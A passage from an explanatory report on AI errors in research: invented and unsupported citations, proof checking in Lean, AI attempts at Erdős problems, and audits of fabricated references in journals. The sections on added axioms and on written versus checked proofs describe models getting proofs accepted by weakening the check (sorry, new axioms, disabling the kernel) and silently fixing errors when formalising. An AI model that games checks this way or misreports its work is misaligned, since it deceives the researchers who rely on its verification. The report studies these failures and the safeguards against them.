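
In one example, a model reported a vaccine's efficacy as about 91% and named the right trial, but gave the PubMed number of an eye study that never mentions vaccines. PubMed, the main index of biomedical articles, numbers its records in sequence, so almost any plausible number belongs to some article. A made-up number will therefore usually lead to a real article that doesn't support the claim. This may partly explain why Jeong found so few fabricated citations and so many unsupported ones. It also fits the fact that most of GLM-5.1's invented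 identifiers were for clinical trials, where far more of the possible numbers are unused.

Deep research reports do worse on a broader measure. Citation recall counts claims rather than citations:

$$\text{citation recall}=\frac{\text{claims that their citations support}}{\text{claims that need a citation}}$$

Hirsch and colleagues measured a recall of 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. Yet TrajectoryKit was competitive with MS-Agent on a general measure of report quality, so a report can score well even when its sources support almost none of it.

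Recall also falls when a claim has no citation, so these figures are compatible with Jeong's lower rates. On a larger set of 50 tasks, AI-Q's recall was 64.5%, but its citation precision, roughly the share of citations that back their claims, was 87.6%. About 12% of its citations were therefore unsupported, which is within the range of Jeong's two judges.

Hirsch and colleagues tried two simple changes to AI-Q on these 50 tasks. They either replaced the researcher's notes with passages copied from the sources or told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. Each change raised recall by about five points, but the standard errors are around four points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Copied passages also raised precision to 94.1%, which makes sense because only 3.8% of those passages had lost important context.

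### Checking claims against the literature

A claim can be wrong even if its source supports it, because the source may be outdated or other studies may contradict it. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) therefore asked experts with PhD-level training to check claims against the wider literature. The claims came from deep research reports that answered questions in the experts' own fields. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers.

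The experts judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. About four in five of these contained a planted error, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored around 80%. The experts must have accepted many false claims. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after three rounds of reviewing verdicts and evidence from increasingly capable AI agents. A correct agent led them to fix a wrong verdict on 22.4% of the test claims, while a wrong agent misled them on 2.8%.

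Excluding the planted errors, 27.0% of the claims in the test set were unsupported or contradicted. Huang and colleagues selected claims that were important and likely to be wrong, so this is not the error rate of a typical report.

An agent can also check claims without human help. DeepFact's checker was 87.2% accurate when running on GPT-5, while older tools that look only at short search results stayed below 60%. With GPT-4.1, the checker was 83.4% accurate and cost $1.16 per claim, or about $230 for a report with 200 claims. Checking ten related claims together reduced the cost to $0.21 per claim, but accuracy fell to 76.3%.

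### Comparing the results

The model dates below are approximate, and the last two rows show how people did on comparable tasks.

| Task | Tested | Kind of error | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding papers | 7 agents, 2026 | Omission | The best agent missed 46% of a 19-paper list | Romanov and colleagues |
| Extracting data from supplied papers | 7 models, 2026 | False statement or omission | 4–18% of expected values wrong or missing | Romanov and colleagues |
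| Summarising studies | Chatbots up to early 2025 | Overgeneralisation | 4.85 times the odds for human summaries | Peters and Chin-Yee |
| Citing from memory | 10 models, 2024–2026 | Fabricated citation or wrong details | 11–57% of references without a close match | Naser |
| Citing web pages | 10 search systems, 2024–2025 | Fabricated citation | 3–13% of links | Rao and colleagues |
| Writing bibliographic records with search | 3 models, 2025–2026 | False statement | 49% of records with a mistake | *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* |
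| Citing biomedical papers and trials | 3 models, 2026 | Fabricated citation | 0.7% of citations | Jeong |
| Citing biomedical papers and trials | 3 models, 2026 | Unsupported citation | 11–16% of real citations | Jeong |
| Writing cited reports | 3 agents, 2025–2026 | Unsupported or uncited claim | 41–93% of claims that need a citation | Hirsch and colleagues |
| Judging whether papers meet reporting criteria | 2 human reviewers | Disagreement | 21% of judgements | Romanov and colleagues |
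| Checking claims in reports | Human experts without AI | Wrong verdict | 39% of hidden test claims | Huang and colleagues |

These rows can't be meaningfully averaged because their percentages have different denominators. Most of the citation rows show percentages of the references a system gave, while the row on finding papers shows a percentage of the references it should have given. An agent that adds ten doubtful papers to a bibliography may therefore miss fewer relevant papers but have a higher share of faulty citations.

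The standards differ as well. Under Naser's strict rule, 57% of Haiku 4.5's references had no match, but under the looser rule only 23% of the same references had no match. The errors also vary in seriousness. A wrong page number wastes a few minutes, but citing a real paper for a claim about a drug that the paper does not support may mislead everyone who trusts the citation.

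## Checking proofs, code and data analysis by machine

A model that checks citations and the expert who checks the model can both be wrong. Mathematics has a stricter test, because a proof assistant such as Lean checks a proof's logic regardless of how convincing its style is.

### How a proof assistant works

A person or a model first writes the claim in a formal language. This Lean code states and proves that the sum of two even numbers is even:

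```
theorem even_sum (a b : Nat) (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩
```

The first two lines state that if $a$ is twice some number $k$ and $b$ is twice some number $m$, then $a+b$ is twice some number $n$. The other lines prove this by setting $n=k+m$. The word `omega` calls a tactic, a program that searches for the missing arithmetic. The tactic has to produce a full proof in a basic language with few rules, and a small program called the kernel checks that proof, so the check does not rely on the tactic being correct. If a model had written `k * m` instead of `k + m`, the tactic would have found no proof and Lean would have reported an error.

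*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a proof checker's acceptance of a proof establishes only that one exact formal statement follows from the stated axioms and definitions. Acceptance does not show that the statement matches the problem someone had in mind, or that the result is new.

### An unreliable generator with a sound checker

Suppose that a share $p$ of a model's proofs are correct. A checker accepts correct proofs with probability $c$ and wrong ones with probability $f$. Among the accepted proofs, the share that are wrong is

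$$\frac{(1-p)f}{(1-p)f+pc}$$

A sound checker never accepts a wrong proof, so $f=0$ and the share of accepted proofs that are wrong is zero, however rarely the model is right. A weak model just needs more attempts, and may never succeed. If $f$ is even slightly above zero, the share depends heavily on how often the model is right. If the checker accepts 5% of wrong proofs ($f=5\%$) and 95% of correct ones ($c=95\%$), and only one proof in a hundred is correct, 84% of the accepted proofs are wrong.

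Language models that judge proofs written in ordinary prose have a much higher $f$ than that. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports tests of several such judges, each required to accept at least 95% of correct proofs. The hardest set came from First Proof, a collection of problems from mathematicians' own unpublished research. On this set, a single model could meet the requirement only by accepting every proof. A majority vote over 16 samples caught 35.9% of the wrong proofs. OSVerify, a system Liu helped to develop, uses one agent to propose errors and another to decide whether they are real. After extra training, it caught 62.3%. If one proof in ten were correct, about 78% of the proofs that OSVerify accepted would still be wrong. The testers deliberately used weak models, so current ones should do better.

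### Seven hundred problems without a proof assistant

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects them on a website. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Tony Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran an AI agent on 700 that the site listed as open. The agent wrote its proofs in prose and used a language model to check them. That check discarded most of the attempts, and human experts graded 200 of the remaining candidates:

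| Verdict | Candidates | Share of those graded |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but only on an unintended reading of the problem | 50 | 25% |
| Meaningfully correct | 13 | 6.5% |

So more than two thirds of the proofs that had passed the model's check were wrong. Feng and colleagues class the 13 problems with meaningful answers, about 2% of the 700, as "addressed". Five of the answers seemed to be new, and the literature already contained solutions to the other eight problems. Liu counts four problems as solved autonomously.

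A proof assistant could have rejected the 137 wrong proofs. It might not have rejected the 50 proofs of an unintended reading, because such proofs can still be valid, and it could not have identified the eight old results.

"Open" on Thomas Bloom's Erdős problems website means only that Bloom does not know of a solution. Researchers at OpenAI overlooked this in October 2025 when they announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found the solutions in existing papers. The literature search was useful, but the claim of a mathematical breakthrough was false.

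### Problem 728

A few months later, AI systems solved an Erdős problem and produced a machine-checked proof. Problem 728 is to determine how large the gap $a+b-n$ can be when $a$, $b$ and $n$ are whole numbers and $a!\,b!$ divides $n!\,(a+b-n)!$, where $a!$ is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to $a$. For example, when $a=7$, $b=5$ and $n=10$, the gap is 2, and $7!\times5!$ is 604,800, which goes into $10!\times2!$ exactly 12 times.

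Kevin Barreto ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro together with Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that writes Lean proofs. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, translated the resulting Lean proof into ordinary mathematics. It shows that for any constants $0<C_1<C_2$, there are infinitely many examples with a gap between $C_1\log n$ and $C_2\log n$. The argument has four steps:

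1. Set $n=2m$, $b=m$ and $a=m+k$, so that the gap is $k$. The condition then says that $\binom{m+k}{k}$ divides $\binom{2m}{m}$.
2. Check this for one prime $p$ at a time. By a theorem of Ernst Kummer, the number of times $p$ divides $\binom{2m}{m}$ equals the number of carries when adding $m$ to itself in base $p$. In binary, 5 is 101, and 101 + 101 has two carries. Accordingly, $\binom{10}{5}=252$ is divisible by 2 twice.
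3. Look for an $m$ that produces many carries for every prime up to $2k$, while none of the numbers from $m+1$ to $m+k$ is divisible by an unusually high power of such a prime. Larger primes cause no trouble.
4. Count the numbers between $M$ and $2M$ that fail one of these conditions. For large $M$, there are fewer failures than numbers, so at least one $m$ works.

The problem must be stated carefully, because without a limit on the size of $a$ and $b$, very large values make the gap arbitrarily large. A Lean proof of that version would be valid but uninteresting, so the theorem requires both numbers to stay below $(1-\varepsilon)n$ for a fixed $\varepsilon > 0$.

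Lean verified that the proof was correct, but people had to judge how new it was. Sothanaphan notes that the strategy resembles earlier work by Erdős and by Carl Pomerance, who extended his own method to get similar results after seeing an early version of the write-up. Liu describes the problem as minor and within reach of known methods.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Formal languages have conventions that can change the meaning of a claim. In Lean's natural numbers, which have no negatives, $3-5$ equals 0, so $(3-5)+5$ equals 5 instead of 3. If a translator picks natural numbers where the author meant integers, the kernel will check the altered claim just as strictly.

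Proving or disproving a formal statement does not always resolve the problem it is based on. AlphaProof Nexus, a system that searches for Lean proofs, proved or disproved 9 of 353 formal statements based on Erdős problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that these nine statements cover seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved. One of the others used the word "density", which has several technical meanings. The system disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under another, and a third version remains open.

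Translating a whole research paper creates more chances for such mistakes, and one wrong definition can make every later lemma irrelevant. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LeanMarathon*, describe a system in which a separate agent checks for these mistakes. One agent drafts formal statements of all the paper's results and leaves the proofs blank. A reviewer agent, which cannot edit the draft, compares the main statements with those supplied by humans. Other agents prove the lemmas only after the reviewer approves the main statements, starting with lemmas that don't depend on anything unproved.

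LeanMarathon formalised all seven target theorems from two papers on four Erdős problems, which required 258 lemmas and theorems. Aristotle, working as a single agent, failed on both papers after tens of hours. The task was to translate and complete arguments already in the papers, not to solve the problems from scratch. A model's review of the statements makes a wrong target less likely but doesn't prove that the targets are right.

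### Added axioms and hidden gaps

A model can also get a proof accepted by weakening the check. Lean lets users mark an unfinished step with `sorry` or declare a new axiom, which could assert the theorem itself. A model might also redefine a term so that the claim becomes trivial, or switch off the kernel for part of the file.

Adamczewski and Bloom guard against these tricks with Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator checks that the submitted theorem and every definition behind it exactly match its own trusted copy of the statement, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again in an isolated environment. Users still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolation, which leaves some room for software bugs, but far less than trusting every proof a model writes.

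### What current models can prove

*FrontierMath Erdős* contains 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose them because a solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of \$300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean. GPT-6 Astra resolved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

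In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra brought its total to five. One was the first problem on Bloom's list, which Erdős posed in 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two selections have the same sum, such as {3, 5, 6, 7}. Erdős conjectured that the largest of $n$ such numbers must be at least a fixed fraction of $2^n$, and Astra disproved this.

More attempts did not help with most of the conjectures. Astra succeeded in all six attempts at one problem and all four at another, but 172 completed attempts at 56 unsolved conjectures produced no solutions. METR's software tasks showed a similar split.

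These failures are all omissions. In the main test, 66 of Astra's 68 attempts reached no accepted result within the spending limit, and no wrong proof counted as a success. The score may also understate Astra's mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument but reach the limit while proving standard results that Lean's library lacks.

### When the written proof differs from the checked one

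Most mathematicians read proofs in prose, and a Lean file may not check the prose that comes with it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of the true statement that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative for $x\ge-1$. The proof factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ instead of $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, so Lean accepted the code without detecting the error in the original argument.

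They found larger mismatches between the written proof and its Lean version in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the proof, and formalising and checking it took another 17. In one lemma, the written paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of the input, but the Lean version needs five, which gives a weaker result. Another estimate differs between the two versions in both its content and its proof.

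Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and don't claim that the written proof is wrong, but they say its intermediate steps need ordinary peer review. A mathematician who borrows the four-derivative lemma for another project would be relying on something that Lean never checked.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. An unreleased model had produced them after attempting about 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative who said that about half of the results were released without full verification. OpenAI warned that some of the unformalised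 results could contain errors.

Errors came to light within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. It also revised 14 others, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to a corrected citation. Lean would have rejected a step with the wrong sign, but a model translating the proof into Lean might have corrected the sign without reporting the change.

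The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the 722 released, but this is not an error rate, because nobody had examined most of the others closely. Liu reports that OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints that claimed progress on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions still held after revision. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the 722 manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs without Lean verification to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

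People will need a long time to work through the rest. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his area of number theory and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

Even complete formal checking does not show whether a paper credits the sources of its ideas. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) came with Lean proofs of all ten results, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

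Outside the AI companies, machine checking is less common than AI-assisted proof. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, used a language model to sort 32,944 mathematics papers posted between March and August 2026 by the AI use their authors disclosed. AI had helped to construct proofs in 1,225 papers and had helped with formalisation or verification in 427. Even if all 427 were among the 1,225, about two thirds of the papers with AI-assisted proofs would report no AI help with formalisation or verification.

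The largest formal proofs are now too long for anyone to read. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Liu writes that Alpöge released it as Lean code, reportedly 17 million lines long, with a short note. To test the claim without reading all the code, a reviewer has to confirm that the final theorem and its definitions express the hypothesis, inspect the list of axioms, and run Lean's kernel on the rest.

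### Code that runs and code that is right

Research code rarely comes with a formal statement of what it should do. Running the code, as most researchers in Eisty's survey did, does not show whether the analysis is wrong.

Suppose that 100 patients take a drug and 20 drop out because it does nothing for them. The other 80 improve by 10 points on average. The Python library pandas skips missing values by default when it computes an average, so a short script will leave out the dropouts and give an improvement of 10 points. If the dropouts are counted as patients who did not improve, the average is 8. Both versions run without a warning, and the right one depends on whether the question concerns everyone who started the drug or only those who kept taking it.

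Automated tests compare a program's output with known answers for chosen inputs. Both versions of the script would pass a test with no missing values. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), Jiawei Liu and colleagues expanded the tests for a popular set of programming problems about 80-fold. The measured success rates of models fell by up to 28.9%, because some programs that had passed the original tests failed on new inputs. The models are old, but code from any model can pass a limited set of tests and still be wrong.

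A proof assistant can go further and prove that a program meets a specification for every possible input. Programmers have verified compilers and parts of operating systems this way. But somebody has to write the specification, which may itself be wrong. The first script meets the specification "Return the average of the recorded values", so a formal proof would certify it.

### Statements from an AI data analyst

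*Kosmos* (Mitchener and colleagues, November 2025) describes an AI system that analyses a dataset, reads papers and writes a report over many hours. Scientists graded 102 statements from its reports and judged 79.4% of them accurate. The numbers of statements in the table follow from the percentages and the total:

| Basis of the statement | Statements | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 85.5% |
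| Literature | 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of several findings | 19 | 57.9% |

A scientist can test the first type by redoing the analysis and the second by opening the cited paper. Kosmos was wrong in about two in five statements of the third type, which combine findings into an interpretation. With only 19 such statements, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The difference still matters because a paper's conclusions consist mostly of such statements.

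### Wrong conclusions from labelled data

Social scientists also use models to label texts, for example to mark which of thousands of posts are hostile, and then run statistics on the labels. Small labelling errors can produce a false finding. Suppose that 20% of the posts from each of two parties are hostile, and that a model recognises 90% of those. It wrongly flags 5% of the harmless posts from party A and 10% of those from party B, perhaps because B's supporters use more slang. The measured rates are then

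$$0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.05=22\%\quad\text{and}\quad0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.10=26\%$$

The model labels 92% of all posts correctly. But with 2,000 posts per party, the measured difference in hostility is statistically significant ($p\approx0.003$) even though the parties are equally hostile. More posts would make this false result look even more certain, because they reduce random error but not bias.

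In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Joachim Baumann and colleagues measured how often labelling data with language models leads to wrong conclusions. They had 18 models repeat 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies, which produced 13 million labels. They tested 2,361 hypotheses on these labels and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. With labels from the leading models of the time, about one conclusion in three was wrong, and with labels from small models, about one in two. The errors included false effects, missed effects, and effects with the wrong sign or size.

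More accurate models reduced the risk but did not remove it, and it was highest for results near the threshold of statistical significance. Common statistical corrections helped little, because they reduced false effects but caused more real ones to be missed. Baumann and colleagues showed that a researcher who tries a few models and rewords the prompt can make almost anything look significant. Human labels reduced false findings, but producing them requires some of the work that the model was supposed to save.

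### Which claims a machine can check

A sound check exists where a claim has an exact form and fixed rules decide it:

| Claim | Mechanical check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem follows from given axioms | The kernel of a proof assistant | Whether the statement is the intended one, and whether it is new |
| An explicit example refutes a conjecture | Exact calculation | Whether the conjecture is stated correctly |
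| A program meets a formal specification | The kernel of a proof assistant | Whether the specification fits the research question |
| A reported number comes from given data and code | Running the code again | Whether the data and the method are right |
| A program works on all inputs, without a specification | None, only tests | Inputs that nobody tested |
| A model's labels support a conclusion | None, only comparison with human labels | Errors in the human labels, and labels that nobody compared |
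| One thing causes another | None from the data alone | The assumptions behind the analysis |
| A finding has a certain meaning or importance | None | The whole judgement |

Some of the checks in the upper half are quick. In July 2026, Alpöge announced a counterexample, found with Claude Fable 5, to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about polynomial functions. The counterexample was an explicit formula, and other mathematicians verified it within a day using the proof assistant Isabelle.

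Causal claims resist this treatment for a reason that better software cannot remove. If people who take a supplement live longer, the supplement may be good for them, or people in good health may be more likely to take it. For any two quantities $x$ and $y$, the probabilities in the data can be split either way:

$$P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$$

The left side reads naturally as $x$ influencing $y$, and the right side as $y$ influencing $x$. Both readings fit the data equally well, so a program given only these data cannot choose between them without further assumptions. A randomised trial provides the missing information, because chance decides who takes the supplement. Where no trial exists, researchers can draw their assumptions as a diagram of causes and derive effects from it using fixed rules developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A program can check that derivation as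 strictly as Lean checks a proof, but it assumes the diagram is correct.

Interpretive claims often have no agreed right answer to check against. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams of researchers the same data and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The teams had made different but defensible choices, such as which other variables to include. Rerunning any team's code would have confirmed its numbers without settling which analysis was right.

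## Human review and the published record

Authors, editors and reviewers all have a chance to correct a paper before it appears in a journal. Model errors that reach print therefore show how well people check in practice, which tests of the models alone cannot measure. Invented references are the easiest of these errors to count.

### References that match nothing

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (May 2026) is the largest audit so far, covering 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Zhenyue Zhao and colleagues searched two large bibliographic databases for each reference's title. They used a small language model to remove entries that were not academic works, such as news articles, and to correct titles that software had extracted incorrectly. Then they searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles.

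An unmatched title may still belong to an obscure real work, so the researchers did not label individual references as fabricated. They estimated how far the share of unmatched titles had risen above its level before language models, which had been fairly steady until late 2022. These are their estimates of the excess in August 2025:

| Collection | Contents | Excess rate | Excess references that month |
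|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints, mainly in mathematics, physics and computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Preprints in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Published biomedical papers | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The audit covered a tenth of recent PubMed Central papers, so the last number is presumably scaled up. If the trend continued to the end of the year, these four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

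The excess is spread thinly over many papers, so a handful of careless authors could not have produced it. On arXiv, the share of papers with a few unmatched references (up to 10% of their list) grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched grew by only 0.1 points.

### Why a second audit found far fewer

*Fabricated citations*, a letter in *The Lancet* also from May 2026, reports much lower numbers. Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and several colleagues (2026) audited 97.1 million references in PubMed Central's open-access papers and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Over the same period, the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose from about 4 to 57.

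In the last quarter of 2025, there were 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. The average paper had about 39 checked references, so roughly 0.013% of checked references were fabricated, about a twentieth of the 0.27% found in the larger audit.

Most of the gap probably comes from which references each team checked. Topaz and colleagues included only references with a PubMed number, 77% of the total. A nonexistent article has no PubMed number, so their audit included an invented reference only if a person or software had attached another article's number to it. All other invented references fall into the 23% that the audit left out. For both audits to be right, about 1.1% of those excluded references would have to be fabricated, which is plausible.

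The two teams also used different standards of proof. The Lancet audit checked each reference and cleared any it found in one of four databases. Three reviewers checked 500 of its entries and put its precision at 91%, but nobody measured how many fabrications it missed. The larger audit counted any unexplained rise in unmatched titles, which could include real papers whose titles a model had badly garbled. The Lancet figure is best read as a minimum, while the larger audit's figure estimates the total, assuming that the level of unmatched titles would have stayed the same without language models.

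Smaller audits of conference papers relied more on checking by hand. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all 17,842 papers from three leading language technology conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) and confirmed at least one invented reference in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. At EMNLP 2025, 3.7% of papers had at least one. In high-performance computing, *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) found 38 references with untraceable or reworded titles in 13 of 353 papers from four conferences, and none in papers from the same conferences in 2021. According to The Decoder, more than 100 fake citations got through peer review at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences.

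### Why published errors can rise while models improve

The share of published references that are fabricated is roughly a product of three things:

$$\text{share from models}\times\text{share of those invented}\times\text{share of inventions that authors miss}$$

Suppose that models supply 1% of all references and invent a fifth of them, and that authors miss half of the inventions. Then 0.1% of published references are fabricated. If models later supply 10% and invent only one in twenty, the published rate rises to 0.25%, even though the models have become four times as reliable. (All these figures are invented.)

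Researchers' use of language models has grown. In the larger audit, arXiv subfields with more signs of AI-assisted writing tended to have more excess references (a correlation of 0.44). The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared. Zhenyue Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is when people began letting search tools and research agents collect their citations, instead of using models mainly to polish their prose.

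Scientists also don't all use the best model, so the published record contains the output of cheap and outdated models as well as leading ones. Models differed widely in Naser's test of references written from memory.

Some authors evidently paste in references without opening them. Even a quick search for the paper would expose an invented title. In a paper whose authors had disclosed using AI only for grammar, Bienz and colleagues found a reference to a real work with a web address ending in a tag that ChatGPT adds to its links.

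Publication also takes time. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a 2013 study in which papers took an average of nine to eighteen months from submission to publication, depending on the field. So a journal article from August 2025 may contain references that a model wrote in early 2024. Preprints appear sooner, which makes it harder to explain the rise on arXiv by publication delay.

Researchers disagree about whether invented references will disappear. Bienz and colleagues expect them to, because they tried to make ChatGPT 5 invent a complete reference and never succeeded, although its references consistently contained extra words, wrong authors and invalid identifiers. Mohammad Hosseini and David Resnik, who study research integrity, expect them to persist because hallucination is "inextricably linked to how LLMs operate", according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed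 papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The theory of pretraining gives their argument little support here, since Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason why models must invent references. But Bienz and colleagues tested only one model, and only informally, and their results suggest that partly wrong references will outlast invented ones.

### What the audits cannot show about cause

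No audit can establish that a model wrote a particular reference. The Lancet letter lists paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers), deliberate misconduct and careless use of AI as possible causes, and the analysis in Practical Neurology could not determine which was responsible. These causes also overlap, since a paper mill can use a chatbot.

Language models seem the most likely cause, given the timing and the absence of such references from the 2021 conference papers. The correlation between AI-assisted writing and excess references is weaker evidence, because haste could explain part of it. Authors in a hurry may be more likely to use AI and less likely to check their references.

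An honest author can also copy an invented reference from another paper or from a database. In one case, Bienz and colleagues found the title of a "mysterious" citation on ResearchGate, a site where anyone can upload papers. The document had bulleted lists in place of paragraphs, and its figures were empty. Someone had uploaded it on the day of the conference's submission deadline, and the same profile later added 40 similar papers.

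The audits found that last authors on arXiv papers with excess references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers, but by 2025 they were publishing about as much. Larger teams had lower rates of excess references, perhaps because more people read the reference list.

The errors also distort credit. Real scientists named in invented references tend to have published more, with 69% more papers than those named in comparable real references. The genuine references in the same papers also lean towards prominent authors, which resembles the preference for highly cited papers that Naser found in models working from memory. Checking whether references exist would not reveal this bias.

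### How much moderators and reviewers catch

Moderators at arXiv screen submissions but do not systematically check references. Zhenyue Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, the excess rate of invented references in these manuscripts was 2.2%, about 4.5 times that in accepted manuscripts. Moderators therefore stop invented references at a higher rate than real ones, presumably because manuscripts that contain them show other signs of poor quality. An estimated 78.8% of invented references still got through, because moderators reject relatively few manuscripts. That estimate is consistent with the 4.5-fold difference if rejected manuscripts contain about 6% of all submitted references.

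Journals did little better. The researchers found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had contained unmatched references, and 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. This figure excludes preprints that journals turned down, so it reflects how often journals corrected references, not how often they rejected papers. It may also be somewhat too high if some of the references were obscure real works, which reviewers had no reason to remove.

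A journal's prestige offers limited protection. In PubMed Central, the most influential tenth of journals had clearly lower rates and the least influential tenth clearly higher ones. Among the rest, rates ranged from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear pattern. Retraction Watch reported that review articles in the Lancet audit had a fabrication rate 57% higher than other papers. This is one of the more worrying findings because doctors often rely on reviews instead of the original studies.

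### Searching for planted errors

Errors in published references show what reviewers miss when they are probably not checking. Researchers can also plant errors in a manuscript and count how many the reviewers find. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* summarises three such trials with human reviewers, who missed most of the errors. In one trial, 68% of reviewers failed to notice that the results did not support the conclusions. Another trial tested short training packages, which helped only modestly.

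AI reviewers have found more errors in similar tests. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial review tools. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, planted 90 errors in AI papers to test a checker built on GPT-5.

| Reviewers | Errors planted | Found | Source |
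|---|---|---|---|
| 221 people, general medical journal | 8 in a manuscript | 2 on average | *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* |
| 203 people | 10 major errors | About a third | *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* |
| 522 people | 9 major errors | 2.6 on average | *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* |
| Single AI systems | 100 in ten psychology papers | 30 to 71 | Litvak |
| GPT-5 checker | 90 in copies of five AI papers | 60% | Bianchi and colleagues |

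The rows do not directly compare people with machines, because each test used its own set of errors. Human reviewers also have to judge whether the work matters, while Bianchi and colleagues told their checker to look only for objective mistakes. Litvak did not count false alarms, so a system that objected to every sentence would have received a perfect score.

Litvak's systems together found 93 of the 100 errors. The seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers. The strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtlest errors. The weakest, which ran on openly available models, caught fewer than 5% of even the blatant errors.

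People may be even worse at finding errors when an AI agent has written the paper. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into such work and asked people to look for them. Some participants could question an "audit agent" with access to the full record of the research, while others had only the paper and the code. The proportion of reported findings that matched the planted errors was nine times as high in the first group, so it was at most about 11% in the second. Queen and colleagues built the audit agent themselves, and an independent test might find a smaller benefit. Their result still suggests that giving reviewers the code achieves little if nobody has time to read tens of thousands of lines of it.

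Seeing an AI's answer first can also impair human judgement. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. These suggestions did not come from a language model, and rating an image differs from reviewing a paper, but a scientist who checks a model's summary also sees the model's version first.

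### Human error rates

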